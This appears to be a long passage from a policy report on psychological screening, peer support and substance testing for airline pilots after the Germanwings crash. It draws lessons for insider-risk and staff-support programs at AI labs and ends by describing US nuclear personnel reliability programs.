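Even so, they concluded that the tests are still useful when applicants fake their answers, because scores from real applicants predicted later misconduct. This is good evidence for ordinary hiring, where many applicants slant their answers, but apparently not so well or so uniformly that the scores become useless. However, an average over thousands of shop workers does not show how well the test works on the few people with the most reason to prepare. A foreign intelligence service could obtain the test, work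 out the answers and coach its candidate.

Forsyth and colleagues list some ways to make faking harder. An employer can warn applicants against it, use questions whose best answer is less obvious, or make applicants choose between statements that sound equally good. They also suggest structured interviews, references and checks of criminal and employment records, which depend less on what applicants write about themselves. These would probably catch some ordinary liars, but a state that can fabricate a candidate's papers can also supply the references.

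## Reviews of Europe's post-2015 airline rules and the case against them

Within four months of the Germanwings crash, European regulators concluded that every airline pilot should undergo a psychological evaluation. EASA's *Task Force on Measures Following the Accident of Germanwings Flight 9525* (July 2015) notes that the co-pilot had already passed one.

A group of 14 people from airlines, crew associations, medicine and national authorities worked on the report. They recommended the evaluation because not every route into the profession included one, so some pilots had never been evaluated. They saw no evidence that repeating it later in a pilot's career would add anything. Their recommendation would therefore bring other airlines closer to what Lufthansa already did. It would do little about illness that begins after hiring, which they left to doctors and support programs.

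### From recommendations to law

The task force decided early on that medical checks needed more changes than cockpit doors did. Besides the evaluation, it recommended random drug and alcohol tests, closer oversight of the doctors who examine pilots, a better balance between patient confidentiality and public safety, and support systems for pilots. It also proposed a European database showing who had last examined each pilot and whether the pilot was currently fit to fly. Otherwise, a pilot refused by one country could apply in another without mentioning the refusal.

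The task force also kept EASA's recommendation of two people in the cockpit at all times, and asked for a review after a year. It considered whether letting more people into the cockpit created a new danger, but found no reported incidents. The cabin crew member who stood in for an absent pilot was there only to help open and close the door. In 2016 EASA relaxed the recommendation and let airlines decide based on their own risk assessments, and in 2017 Lufthansa and other German airlines dropped the practice.

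This reversal is weak evidence against requiring two people to approve sensitive actions at an AI lab. A flight attendant standing by the door may not recognize a dangerous setting and has little power to overrule a pilot, but a second engineer can read a proposed change to a training run and reject it before it takes effect.

The Flight Safety Foundation reported that EASA sent its legislative proposals to the European Commission in December 2016. The Commission then adopted *Commission Regulation (EU) 2018/1042* (2018), which gave airlines until August 2020 to comply. The pandemic delayed the deadline to 14 February 2021, almost six years after the crash.

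The regulation gives airlines three main duties:

- They must ensure that pilots have had a psychological assessment before they begin line flying, meaning ordinary commercial service.
- They must give all pilots access to a "proactive and non-punitive" support program, with confidentiality as a precondition.
- They must have a policy to prevent and detect misuse of alcohol and drugs, and must tell the authorities about any confirmed positive test.

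The task force had wanted airlines to run random tests themselves. Under the regulation, government inspectors carry out random alcohol tests on pilots and cabin crew, usually while checking parked aircraft. Anyone who fails or refuses must stop work.

Drug and alcohol testing has a stronger basis than the psychological assessment. The task force cited an analysis of 31 airline accidents worldwide between 1980 and 2011 that had a medical cause. Twenty had a psychiatric cause, and drugs or alcohol accounted for 12 of those. Chemical tests can detect these substances, and a second sample can confirm the result. No comparable test exists for the causes of the other eight.

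### An assessment of fit with the job

EASA's guidance defines the psychological assessment in more detail than the regulation does, and the UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Guidance Material for the Psychological Assessment of Pilots* (2020) reproduces that guidance. The assessment should cover at least cognitive abilities, personality traits, professional competence and the social skills needed to work in a crew. A psychologist who knows aviation should conduct or oversee it. An operator with no more than 20 full-time staff may use a simpler internal assessment.

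The guidance states that the assessment should not be treated or conducted as a clinical evaluation. Aviation Week's *Europe's Flight Crew Mental Health Rules Take Effect* explains that it is meant to establish whether a pilot and a company suit each other, though many in the industry were confused about this. The regulation's wording may have contributed to the confusion, because it states two aims. One is to identify a pilot's attributes and suitability for the work, and the other is to reduce the likelihood of "negative interference with the safe operation of the aircraft". The second aim sounds like preventing sabotage, but the assessment's method suits only the first.

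Pilots should have the psychological assessment within the 24 months before they start line flying, unless the airline can show that an older one is still adequate. In the Germanwings case, more than two years passed between the co-pilot's selection tests and his first commercial flight, so the airline would have had to assess him again or justify not doing so. But he relapsed only after he had started flying commercially. A psychologist assessing him before then would probably have met a healthy man with a history of depression, and the assessment was not designed to judge what that history meant.

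Airlines can also comply with very little testing. The UK CAA advised that many would need to change their selection procedures only slightly or not at all. They could assume that anyone with a current license had the necessary cognitive abilities, and judge personality from an interview, references and a résumé. Psychometric tests were optional. One airline could therefore satisfy the rule with a full assessment center and another with a few extra interview questions. An AI lab that copied the European wording could end up with a process close to its existing job interviews.

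### EASA's first evaluation

The regulation also requires EASA to keep reviewing whether the measures work. EASA's *Survey on implementation of provisions concerning support programmes* (2023) describes the three online questionnaires that the agency mainly relied on for its first review. One was for national authorities, with a single reply per country. Another was for airlines, professional associations, and companies that run support programs or tests for airlines. The third was for pilots, cabin crew and other staff with safety duties. EASA asked for replies by 17 March 2023, about two years after the rules took effect.

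Franklin (2024), in *Peer Support Evaluation* on EASA's website, summarized the agency's *Evaluation report on the implementation of support programmes*. A very high percentage of the operators that replied said they had put the measures into operation, though some had not completed every part. But the operators that replied made up only about 14 percent of commercial airplane operators in EASA's member states and 5 percent of helicopter operators.

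*What effective mental health support looks like and how to do it?* (Droog, 2025) cites the evaluation's finding that 93 percent of responding operators used peer support, but the low response rate makes that figure hard to interpret. If it applied to airplane operators alone, of whom 14 percent responded, the survey would show that about 13 percent of all airplane operators had peer support and about 1 percent did not. It would provide no information about the other 86 percent. An operator that has ignored a legal duty has an obvious reason not to answer its regulator's questionnaire about it.

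The survey may still cover more of the industry than the response rate suggests, because a few large airlines employ many of the pilots. In 2021 a director of the Centre for Aviation Psychology, which sells peer support programs, told Aviation Week that most, if not all, big operators had a program, while smaller operators were finding it harder. About 150 of Europe's 600 or 700 operators had approached his company. He could not tell how many of the rest had made other arrangements and how many had done nothing.

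Operators told EASA that they had struggled to find mental health professionals, suitable peers, qualified psychologists and testing companies. They also cited tight budgets and the pandemic, which had limited training and management time. Small operators and helicopter companies had the most difficulty. An AI lab has more money than a small helicopter company, but it would also need psychologists who understand its work, and there may be very few.

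The evaluation recommended better quality control for the psychological assessments, including the standards of providers, the validity of the tests and openness with pilots about the process. EASA had already told operators in its guidance to use validated assessments, so the recommendation suggests that the agency could not rely on operators to do so, at least not without more help.

Pilots and cabin crew largely supported the rules, but not all believed the measures were effective. Their comments called for better protection of personal data and privacy. According to Droog, 63 percent of crew who had not used a support program trusted it, and 21 percent of crew would rather avoid their employer and colleagues when seeking help. Crew who distrust an employer's program may also distrust a questionnaire from the regulator, so actual distrust could be higher.

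EASA had little data on the use of the measures and concluded that it was too early to judge whether they worked. In November 2025, nearly three years after the evaluation's surveys closed, Droog, who represents a group that promotes peer support for pilots, said there was still little scientific evidence that such programs work, partly because the data stay hidden inside them. The confidentiality that makes pilots more willing to use a program also makes the program harder to evaluate.

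### Objections from pilots and regulators

Three weeks after the task force reported, the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA) published its objections in *Mental Health Requirements for Active Pilots* (2015). It called extensive psychological evaluation in routine medical examinations unproductive, not cost-effective and a gross invasion of privacy. IFALPA argued that serious mental illness was relatively rare among pilots and its onset impossible to predict, that the screening tools were unreliable, and that testing would create only an illusion of greater safety.

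The federation replaced that paper in March 2025 but kept its main argument. IFALPA's *Mental Health Requirements for Active Pilots* (2025) cites MESAFE's finding that routine questionnaires are ineffective for screening pilots and warns that they may create a false sense of safety. The federation represents the pilots who would lose their licenses, so it has an interest in opposing the tests. But false reassurance is a real danger. A manager who knows that an employee passed a psychological test could easily dismiss a colleague's worry about that employee, much as many American security officials put too much trust in a passed polygraph.

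IFALPA opposes extensive testing at working pilots' regular medical examinations, but Europe's main rule requires one assessment before a pilot starts commercial flying, so the objection does not quite apply to it. The task force itself saw no evidence for repeating the assessment. IFALPA's argument would apply more directly to an AI lab that gave all its existing staff a yearly questionnaire.

IFALPA wants pilots to talk openly with the doctors who examine them instead of filling in questionnaires. The doctor would record only that they had discussed mental health, and would intervene formally only in rare cases. If there were strong evidence that a pilot needed a psychiatric assessment, the pilot would help choose the assessor from an agreed list and could ask for a second opinion. The assessment's result could not be the only reason for taking away a license.

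These safeguards would protect a harmless pilot from a false positive, and an AI lab could adopt most of them. The lack of records is harder to defend. The task force warned that some pilots choose a lenient examiner or move between countries to avoid declaring an illness. If the first doctor keeps no record, the next one has no history to check. But a pilot who expects a record of everything he says may not tell either doctor about an illness. IFALPA's proposal depends on how many more pilots would speak openly without a record, and IFALPA offers no evidence on this.

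The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decided in June 2016 not to require psychological tests for pilots. 50SkyShades' *The FAA Says Airline Pilots Don't Need Psychological Testing* reports that FAA administrator Michael Huerta's reason was that a test shows a pilot's mental health at one moment and gives no insight into later problems. The FAA instead encouraged airlines and unions to expand peer support, promoted mental health hotlines, and gave examining doctors more training in spotting warning signs.

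Huerta's objection is strong against a one-time clinical test, as the Germanwings case shows. It is weaker against tests of traits such as conscientiousness, which change slowly. It also applies to the medical examinations the FAA itself requires every six or twelve months, which likewise record a pilot's health on a single day.

American practice is closer to Europe's than the disagreement suggests. The FAA has declined to require personality tests, but an FAA doctor said that US airlines generally give them to applicants anyway. The airlines use them to see whether applicants will fit in with the company, not to find mental illness. European law requires a similar assessment and adds some standards.

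### What British rules now require

Britain had supported the EU regulation, but its transition out of the EU ended on 31 December 2020, six weeks before the delayed rules took effect, so it had to decide which parts to adopt. In 2021, the UK CAA's *Opinion and Instruction Document* recommended the support programs and the measures on alcohol and drugs, but not compulsory psychological assessment, because the regulator did not think there was enough scientific or medical evidence for it.

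The British regulator still agreed that there should be some form of assessment, and promised to look for another way to reach the same level of safety. Aviation Week reported that the regulator wanted to separate recruitment, which judges whether a candidate suits the job, from tests meant to predict future behavior. EASA could fairly answer that its assessment was always part of recruitment, but then it is less clear why a law written in response to a deliberate crash should require it.

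Britain still does not require the assessment, though British airlines remain free to assess applicants. The current legal text, *Subpart A General Requirements*, requires operators to take all reasonable measures to stop anyone recklessly or negligently endangering an aircraft. The EU version also covers intentional acts.

The rules on support are more detailed. Under the guidance in the UK CAA's *Decision No. 35* (2023), a program should let pilots come forward themselves, get professional advice and, where appropriate, take a temporary break from flying. It should use trained peers where available and address the risk that pilots will hide problems for fear of losing their license. Without the pilot's consent, the airline may receive only anonymous data. However, the airline and the program's provider should agree in advance how to handle serious safety concerns, and in defined cases the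 program refers the pilot to an aviation doctor.

A lab would need the same kind of exception and would have to decide what counts as serious. A threat to delete a model plainly does. An employee who tells a peer supporter that the company is reckless and that outsiders should know may be planning a theft, considering a lawful report to a regulator, or just complaining. If the exception covers all three, staff with doubts about safety will probably stay away from the program.

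### The psychologists' defense

The Aerospace Medical Association, a professional body for aviation and space medicine, agrees with IFALPA about routine examinations but not about hiring. Its *Aerospace Mental Health Work Group Report* repeats the association's earlier advice that in-depth testing for serious mental illness at every periodic medical examination is unproductive and not cost-effective. The report makes exceptions for pilots joining an airline and pilots with a history of mental illness. The second exception might have led to closer follow-up of the Germanwings co-pilot.

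The psychologists in the working group distinguish two kinds of assessment. "Select-in" assessment looks for the abilities and traits of a good pilot. "Select-out" assessment looks for mental disorders that should keep someone from flying, and only a trained clinical psychologist should carry it out. They recommend both, but most airlines leave select-out assessment to the routine medical examination.

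For select-out assessment they favor the MMPI-2, a long questionnaire about symptoms of mental disorder. They argue that a competent psychologist can use it to identify undiagnosed illness that would threaten safety, and they cite more than 6,000 journal articles in its support. Psychologists have also established how pilots usually score. A score that is unusual in the general population may be normal among pilots, so using general norms can produce both false positives and missed cases. The assessment would also include medical records, an interview and observation.

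This is the best argument for clinical testing at hiring, and it counters the complaint that the available tests are invalid for pilots. But James Butcher is an author of all four works the report cites for the claim about identifying dangerous illness, and he was also the first author of the test's manual. Evidence that a test can detect a disorder also doesn't show that using it prevents crashes. The psychologists themselves say an assessment describes a person's current state better than it predicts a future disorder.

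They also defend a more demanding approach than the European rule, which covers only the select-in half of what the working group recommends. On that half, the group cites a review of 15 sets of pilot selection tests, which found that several followed good practice but that the sets had significant weaknesses overall.

The psychologists accept that few countries have enough trained clinicians to do the work properly, and call select-out testing a long-term goal for airlines worldwide. They also warn that a program that looks thorough but lacks validated methods or qualified staff harms safety, which is close to IFALPA's warning about false reassurance. An AI lab would need to know how healthy AI researchers usually score before its psychologists could treat an unusual score as a warning.

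### The absence of another crash

No pilot of a European airline is known to have deliberately crashed a passenger flight since the Germanwings crash. This is weak evidence that the rules work, because such crashes were already so rare that Europe would probably have had none even without the rules.

The earlier count included seven deliberate or possibly deliberate crashes worldwide in about 35 years, or 0.2 a year. If European airlines operate a quarter of the world's flights and their pilots are as likely as others to cause such a crash, the expected number for Europe is 0.05 a year, or one every 20 years. If crashes occur independently and at a steady rate, the chance of none in a given period is e^(−n), where n is the expected number in that period.

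| Period without a crash | Expected crashes if the rules had no effect | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|
| Since the rules took effect (5.8 years) | 0.29 | 75% |
| Since Germanwings (11.7 years) | 0.59 | 56% |
| 60 years | 3.0 | 5% |

If the rules did nothing, there would have been about a 75 percent chance of no such crash since February 2021. Someone who began by thinking it equally likely that the rules prevent every such crash or none should now put the chance that they prevent every one at about 57 percent. If the rules were useless, it would take about 60 years for the chance of having had no such crash to fall to 5 percent.

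The result does not depend much on the exact count. Over 32 years, eight of the accidents that the task force cited had a psychiatric cause other than drugs or alcohol. That is one every four years, though some may not have been deliberate. Using that rate lowers the 75 percent figure only to about 70 percent. If the rate changes over time, as the study of private pilots after September 2001 suggests, a quiet period is even harder to interpret.

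The same reasoning would also support the opposite policy. None of the seven crashes between 1980 and 2015 involved a US airline, and the FAA did not require psychological tests in those years, but this does not show that the lack of testing kept American passengers safe.

An AI lab would learn even less from a few years without a known theft after it introduced screening. It has no 35-year record to help it estimate how many thefts to expect. A theft can also go unnoticed for months, as Linwei Ding's did at Google, whereas an airline always knows when it has lost an aircraft.

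## Surveys of concealment and the records of support programs

Deliberate crashes are too rare to show whether Europe's support programs work, but concealment is common enough to measure. Several research teams have used anonymous surveys to ask pilots how they feel and what they keep from their doctors. Support programs also record how many pilots contact them, although they publish little of this data.

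### Depression in anonymous surveys

The best-known survey began within weeks of the Germanwings crash. Wu, Donnelly-McLay and colleagues (2016), in *Airplane pilot mental health and suicidal thoughts*, recruited airline pilots through unions, airlines, newsletters, advertisements and postcards. They described the survey as a study of pilots' general health, which made it less likely to attract mainly people with a mental illness. Pilots in more than 50 countries began 3,485 questionnaires and finished 1,837.

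Of the 1,848 pilots who answered the questions about depression, 233 (12.6 percent) met the study's threshold for depression, a score of at least 10 out of 27 on the PHQ-9. This standard questionnaire covers nine symptoms over the past two weeks. Seventy-five pilots (4.1 percent) had thoughts during those two weeks of hurting themselves or being better off dead. Many of these pilots were still flying. Among respondents who had worked in the previous month, 13.6 percent met the threshold and 3.5 percent had such thoughts. Only 3.1 percent of participants reported ever being diagnosed with depression.

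The gap between 12.6 and 3.1 percent looks like hidden illness, and some of it probably is. But Wu and colleagues cite a sensitivity and specificity of 88 percent for this threshold. With that specificity, the questionnaire would flag 12 percent of a group in which nobody was depressed. If both figures held among pilots, the share who really had depression would be below 1 percent:

(0.126 − 0.12) ÷ (0.88 − 0.12) ≈ 0.008

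The true share could well be higher, because the questionnaire may wrongly flag fewer healthy pilots than it did healthy people in the studies behind those figures. Still, the 12.6 percent are pilots who reported symptoms, and they do not necessarily have an illness. A pilot who sleeps badly and feels tired nearly every day has 6 of the 10 points needed to be counted, and airline schedules can cause both symptoms.

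The sample could be biased in either direction. Severely depressed pilots may have been less likely to finish a half-hour questionnaire, while pilots who had experienced mental illness may have been more willing to answer. Newer surveys give higher figures. *The Association of Sleep Duration and Sleep Quality With Depression and Anxiety*, a study of Chinese commercial pilots, reports that researchers using a similar questionnaire found depression in 17.2 percent of pilots in Australia and 18.0 percent in Europe. Its own figure of 23.3 percent is not comparable because it includes everyone who scored 5 or more.

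Rates are much lower when pilots can be identified. Wu and colleagues cite 1.9 percent among airline pilots in a New Zealand health survey and 0.06 percent in US Air Force medical records. *Reflecting on the Germanwings Disaster*, a 2018 review, suggests that pilots' fear for their careers may explain why anonymous studies find higher rates. That fear probably explains part of the difference, but a diagnosis in a medical file is also a much stricter measure than a questionnaire score.

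Even if pilots answered honestly, their answers would be a poor way to find a dangerous one. If 3.5 percent of the 200,000 pilots assumed in the earlier estimate had thoughts of death or self-harm in any two weeks, that would be 7,000 pilots, while a deliberate crash happens about once every five years. If an airline grounded everyone who admitted to such thoughts, other pilots would soon stop admitting to them.

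The survey also links depression to verbal harassment at work, which employers can address without knowing who is depressed. Among pilots who had recently worked, 9 of the 21 who reported frequent harassment (43 percent) were over the depression threshold, compared with 11 percent of those who reported none. The group of 21 is tiny, and a single survey cannot establish whether the harassment or the depression came first.

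### Avoided care and withheld information

Hoffman, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Multinational comparison study of aircraft pilot healthcare avoidance behaviour*, compared two internet surveys that asked certified pilots directly about concealment. Of 3,765 American and 1,405 Canadian pilots, 56 percent and 55 percent respectively had at some time avoided health care for fear of losing their flying status. *Embracing the Principles of Preventative Medicine* (2023), an article from the pilots' union ALPA, reports that 26.8 percent of the Americans had misrepresented or withheld information when they did seek care.

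These figures are easy to misread. The respondents were not all airline pilots, and pilots who resent the medical rules may have been more willing to take part. The question also covered a pilot's whole history and any kind of health care, so a pilot who once put off seeing a doctor about a sore knee counts the same as one who has hidden psychosis for years.

Military pilots report even more avoidance. In *Self-Reported Health Care Avoidance Behavior in U.S. Military Pilots*, Hoffman, Aden and colleagues (2022) surveyed 264 of them and found that 72 percent had avoided care and 42.5 percent had withheld information at a medical screening. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, about 15 percent of civilian pilots said they had flown with a new symptom they thought a doctor should evaluate, roughly half the military rate.

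The Canadian figure is relevant to the debate over medical confidentiality after the Germanwings crash. Canada requires doctors to report patients who endanger the public. *Duty of Notification and Aviation Safety* explains that in the United States the duty falls more specifically on the doctors who examine pilots. If a general duty to report drove many pilots away from doctors, Canadian pilots should avoid care more than American pilots do. After adjusting for age, sex and type of pilot, the researchers found that Canadians avoided it slightly less. This is evidence against the fear that such a duty would backfire, but it is weak because both samples were self-selected and some Canadian pilots may not know about the duty.

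A French survey comes closer to measuring how much the threat to a career matters. Percheron, Prouvost-Keller and colleagues (2025), in *Mental health of airline pilots in France*, recruited 1,220 pilots through a national pilots' union in the autumn of 2022. In the survey, 28.3 percent said they would not disclose a mental health problem to their medical examiner, and 54.0 percent said they would if their career were safe. People often misjudge what they would do in a situation they have not faced, and a union's members may be unusually wary of examiners. Even so, this is the kind of evidence IFALPA did not offer for its claim that pilots would talk more openly if doctors kept fewer records.

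Pilots also doubt that the examinations work. Researchers on MESAFE, a European project on pilots' mental health, surveyed 166 pilots, a third of them certified in Norway, and 165 air traffic controllers. EASA's *Aeromedical Mental Health Assessment* reports that 70.5 percent of the pilots disagreed that the current assessment effectively detects mental health problems that affect safety. Among those who said how long the mental health part of a renewal took, 82 percent said less than 15 minutes.

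The same survey suggests that colleagues could notice distress more easily at an AI lab than in a cockpit. About 52 percent of the pilots found it hard to spot signs of mental distress in colleagues, while about 52 percent of the controllers found it easy. Controllers may find it easier because they work beside the same people week to week, as most lab staff do. About 4 in 10 people in each group said they took action when a colleague showed signs of stress that could affect safety. Most of the others said no such case had arisen, and few mentioned fear of repercussions.

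Colleagues matter partly because people are poor judges of themselves. *Barriers and Facilitators to Mental Health Support Among Airline Pilots*, a 2025 review, reports that pilots tend to be overconfident about their own mental health and less confident about their colleagues'. A program that relies entirely on self-referral will miss pilots who wrongly think they are fine.

Better publicity for support programs would probably not be enough to persuade many more pilots to come forward. In interviews with American airline pilots for *Understanding Pilots' Perceptions of Mental Health Issues* (2024), 90 percent felt they understood the help available, yet few were willing to discuss mental health at all. The interviews also suggested that some medical examiners steer pilots toward the "right" answers to keep them flying. If so, an examiner's record can show no problem even when both the examiner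 and the pilot suspect one.

Concealing a health problem can do harm even when nobody intends sabotage. *Duty of Notification and Aviation Safety* links 5 percent of fatal accidents in American general aviation (mostly private flying) in 2015 to health problems that the pilot had not reported, and treats this figure as a minimum. A program that persuades people to seek treatment could therefore be worthwhile even if it never stops anyone who means to do harm.

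### Why stricter screening can produce more silence

A pilot who discloses an illness may get treatment sooner but risks losing their license and the income that depends on it. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that 66 percent of paid civilian pilots had avoided care in some way, compared with 44 percent of unpaid ones. Fear of losing income could explain the difference, but so could the stricter medical standards that paid pilots generally have to meet.

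The fear looks exaggerated when compared with official figures. EPPSI's *Pilot Peer Support Programmes* (2019), a guide from a group of European pilots, aviation doctors and psychologists, cites an FAA doctor's figure that in 2017 the agency refused a certificate in 0.08 percent of reported mental health cases. According to the guide, fewer than 1 percent of pilots who report a mental health problem lose their license permanently in most countries with well-established regulators.

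But the low rate of permanent loss does not count the months a pilot may spend grounded while waiting for a decision. It also covers only pilots who disclosed an illness. Those with the most serious illnesses may have kept quiet because they expected a refusal, so their risk of permanent loss could be much higher than 1 percent.

Screening can reduce the number of ill employees a lab knows about if it discourages people from coming forward. Suppose 100 employees at a lab are seriously ill, and 40 of them tell someone who can help. The lab then introduces a compulsory questionnaire that identifies 30 percent of those who stay silent. If the same 40 still come forward, the lab knows of 58 (40 + 0.3 × 60). If the questionnaire frightens staff so much that only 10 come forward, the lab knows of 37 (10 + 0.3 × 90), three fewer than before.

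In this example, the questionnaire does more harm than good only if voluntary disclosures fall steeply, from 40 to 14 or fewer. But people who hide an illness from their employer will often hide it on a form too. If the questionnaire identifies only 10 percent of the silent group, a fall from 40 to 33 would cancel its benefit. The surveys of pilots each covered a single point in time, so they do not show how far disclosure falls when an employer tightens its rules.

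### What happens when a pilot contacts a peer support program

EPPSI, the group behind the guide, wants peer support to succeed, so it is not a neutral judge. But its guide describes in detail how these programs work. A pilot makes contact through a telephone line, website or app, ideally one the airline does not host. In the website version, the system texts all the trained peers, and one who has time takes the case and texts the pilot to arrange a call. EPPSI prefers a text because it lets the pilot choose when and how to reply, which it sees as a small first step toward regaining control.

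The peer is a working pilot who has three or four days of initial training and holds no post in management or the union. On the call, the peer asks about the problem, listens, and helps the other pilot work out what to do without proposing a solution. A mental health professional, preferably a psychologist who knows aviation, advises the peer throughout. In smaller programs, a pilot who seeks help may never speak to this professional.

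EPPSI estimates that up to 5 percent of pilots need some help with their mental well-being at any given time, and that conversations with a peer are enough for 70 to 80 percent of them. Peers refer the rest to medical treatment, time off work, or help with problems such as debt, gambling or a failing marriage. Time off is the most common need, and many pilots do not know that their airline already offers it.

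At the same rates, a lab with 5,000 staff would have up to 250 people who need some help, of whom 50 to 75 would need more than a peer could give. EPPSI recommends that peers make up 0.5 to 1 percent of the workforce, or 25 to 50 people at this lab.

The program passes only anonymous totals to the airline. Staff may break confidentiality only if someone appears likely to attempt suicide, someone threatens the safety of others, or staff learn of a crime that has happened or is likely to happen. In the last case, the mental health professional decides whether to tell the authorities.

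A different procedure applies when a colleague or relative is worried about a pilot:

1. A peer first encourages the worried person to talk to the pilot directly, and offers advice on how to do it.
2. If the person will not do so, the mental health professional decides whether to act or wait for further reports.
3. If the professional decides to act, a peer usually telephones the pilot. The pilot may give a convincing explanation, accept help or deny the problem.
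4. After an unconvincing denial, the professional may call as well. If the pilot still refuses help and may be a danger to flights, the professional can break confidentiality.
5. The professional consults the airline's medical department or the regulator, which may want to see the pilot in person. If they remove the pilot from duty, managers learn only that the pilot is sick.

These steps protect pilots from malicious or mistaken reports, but they take time and give a determined person several chances to explain away the concern. The Germanwings case and the research on lie detection give little support to EPPSI's confidence that a pilot who fools a colleague is unlikely to fool a professional. Keeping notes helps, because a second report about the same pilot then carries more weight, but some programs keep none for fear of losing pilots' trust.

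EPPSI also stresses that peer support is not an emergency service. A conversation with a peer might have helped the Germanwings co-pilot in December 2014, but probably not by March 2015.

### What program records show

The highest published rate of use is at the Australian airline Qantas, where pilots have had a peer program since 1991, set up after a bitter strike. Fielding reports in *Peer support programmes*, an article for the British pilots' union, that the program handled more than 430 contacts in 2018 at an airline with about 2,300 pilots. That is about 19 contacts per 100 pilots, though one pilot may account for several. American Airlines' program, founded in 2011 for about 15,000 pilots, handles thousands of calls a year.

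By comparison, EPPSI cites one large European airline where, in the years before 2015, no more than 0.5 percent of pilots took mental health problems to the company's occupational health department. The comparison is rough because the airlines, years and ways of counting differ. But the gap is so large that it probably reflects a real difference in whom pilots are willing to call.

Setting up a peer program does not guarantee that many people will use it. Some new British programs attracted far fewer pilots than similar ones elsewhere, which puzzled Fielding, a welfare representative for the union. The emerging explanation was a lack of trust, since pilots stayed away if they had the slightest suspicion that a program belonged to management.

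The programs' outcomes are much harder to judge than their use. The programs themselves report that 70 to 80 percent of cases need no support beyond a peer, which means only that those cases ended there. Some of those pilots may have recovered, some would have recovered anyway, and others may have given up on the program. EPPSI recommends that each program report to its oversight committee the types of cases and the number of successful returns to flying. These figures would be far more informative if programs published them.

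Even complete records would mainly show whether a program helps people in distress. Program staff can count the pilots who called, took time off and went back to work, and can ask them later how they are, but they have no way to count the crashes the program prevented. If a pilot with suicidal thoughts calls a peer, gets treatment and returns to duty, the program has probably helped that person, but the pilot would almost certainly never have crashed a plane even without that help.

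The closest evidence about dangerous people comes from cases that colleagues report. EPPSI describes these cases as a small share of the total but gives no number. A lab that set up such a program could publish how many reports it received, how many led it to remove someone's access, and how many of those decisions it later reversed. These figures would show whether the lab was overreacting, but not how many dangerous employees went unreported. A planned theft like Linwei Ding's would probably never appear in them.

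### HIMS and monitored return to work

HIMS is an American program that returns pilots with alcohol or drug dependence to work under monitoring. Unlike in peer support, the pilot's license depends on cooperating. EPPSI calls the program extremely effective against addiction, without giving figures, and notes that its designers did not intend it for mental illness. Even so, according to *Copycats in Pilot Aircraft-Assisted Suicides after the Germanwings Incident*, doctors with HIMS training may also evaluate pilots who want to keep flying while they take one of four antidepressants.

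Anyone who quotes a success rate for a program like this should explain how they calculated it. Suppose 100 pilots enter treatment, 20 drop out, and 72 of the other 80 stay sober. The program could report a success rate of 90 percent among those who finished or 72 percent among those who started. Neither figure would include pilots who hid their drinking to avoid the program.

Pressure to accept treatment can help someone who denies a real addiction, but a pilot who disputes a mistaken diagnosis may also have to accept treatment or give up flying. Confidential calls to a peer carry no such penalty, so a lab that combined them with compulsory treatment in one program would risk discouraging people from calling. An independent second opinion would be a sensible minimum for any compulsory program.

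Monitored return also works better for problems that a test can detect. Laboratory tests can show whether a pilot has been drinking, so the pilot can prove that the problem is under control. There is no equivalent test for an employee whom managers suspect of disloyalty. An AI lab could therefore use this model for substance dependence, but hardly for grievance or ideological conviction.

### American efforts to make disclosure safer

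American lawmakers have focused on making it less risky to disclose mental health problems rather than on adding tests. One reason was a case in late 2023, when prosecutors charged an off-duty Alaska Airlines pilot with trying to disable a jet's engines in flight. Reuters' *US Senate approves legislation to address pilot, air traffic control mental health* (2026) reports that the pilot told police he was having a nervous breakdown.

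In 2024, an FAA advisory committee on mental health and medical clearances made recommendations to the agency. The House of Representatives passed the Mental Health in Aviation Act in September 2025, and the Senate unanimously passed an amended version in late September 2026. Ryan (2026) reports in *Senate Passes Pilot Mental Health Bill* that the House must act again before the bill can reach the president. The bill will lapse if the House does not act before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

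The Senate's version would require or fund several changes:

- The FAA would have 18 months to update its medical certification rules, and two years to adopt the committee's applicable recommendations or explain to Congress why it had not.
- It would regularly review its "special issuance" process for pilots with mental health conditions, including whether to accept more medications and treatments.
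- It would consider letting specially trained examiners issue more certificates without sending the case to the agency.
- It could receive up to $15 million a year through fiscal 2028 to train examiners, hire psychiatrists and reduce the backlog of cases.
- It would run a public campaign to encourage pilots to seek care.

The Senate also passed a bill that would require the FAA to publish clear guidance on which medications pilots may take and how long they must wait before flying. Daleo (2026) reports wide support for both bills among aviation associations in *U.S. Senate Passes Aviation Mental Health Legislation*. Ryan notes that the FAA has already given examiners more authority over some mental health renewals.

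Most of these measures aim to reduce delay and uncertainty, which makes sense if few pilots lose their license permanently but many fear a long and unpredictable process. None of the provisions Ryan describes would pay pilots while they wait for a decision. One pilot in the MESAFE survey thought many colleagues would open up if employers had to insure them on full pay until they recovered, and saw "no chance" of them doing so without that requirement.

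### When staff come forward

The surveys and program records suggest that a few conditions encourage people to seek help, though most of the evidence is self-reported or comes from people who run support programs. Trials of support in other workplaces can test cause and effect more directly.

Practitioners stress independence from management more than any other condition. EPPSI recommends that an outside body run the program and control its data, even if the airline pays for it. Pilots also need to know the exceptions to confidentiality before they call, since a single unexpected disclosure could destroy a whole workforce's trust. European rules open the programs to contract pilots, and EPPSI recommends letting families call too. A lab has good reason to copy both, because contractors may have the same access as employees, and relatives may notice a change before anyone at work does.

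Income matters as well. A lab has more freedom here than an airline, because no government doctor has to approve an AI researcher's return to work. It could promise that anyone who steps back from a sensitive post while ill will keep their salary, continue to vest stock and have a way to return to the job. This would cost little compared with training a frontier model, and staff could check whether the lab had kept its promise to others.

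Privacy may be harder to protect at a lab than at an airline. Airline crews change from flight to flight, so a pilot who is off sick attracts little notice. If one of a dozen people who can move model weights loses that access, the other eleven will notice and may guess why. A lab could make the reason harder to guess by suspending sensitive access for everyone on leave, including people on vacation or caring for a new baby.

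## Records of vetting and reliability programs in nuclear, biological and secret work

American nuclear programs routinely take people off sensitive work when their health or conduct raises doubts, and have procedures for letting them return. The Personnel Reliability Program covers military staff whose duties involve nuclear weapons. The Human Reliability Program covers sensitive jobs at the Department of Energy, which runs the weapons laboratories.

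### How the nuclear programs work

The Energy Department's program combines checks that most employers keep apart. According to the Department of Energy's *What Is the HRP?* and the rules that the legal site FindLaw reproduces, certification, which staff renew every year, runs roughly as follows:

1. The employer gives the program's doctor and psychologist an analysis of the tasks in the job. They may not examine anyone without it.
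2. The doctor carries out a medical assessment. The psychologist carries out an evaluation, which includes a psychological test every third year.
3. The employee's supervisor reviews the employee's reliability.
4. A manager considers these results along with drug and alcohol tests, and recommends whether to certify the employee.
5. A personnel security specialist checks the employee's security file.

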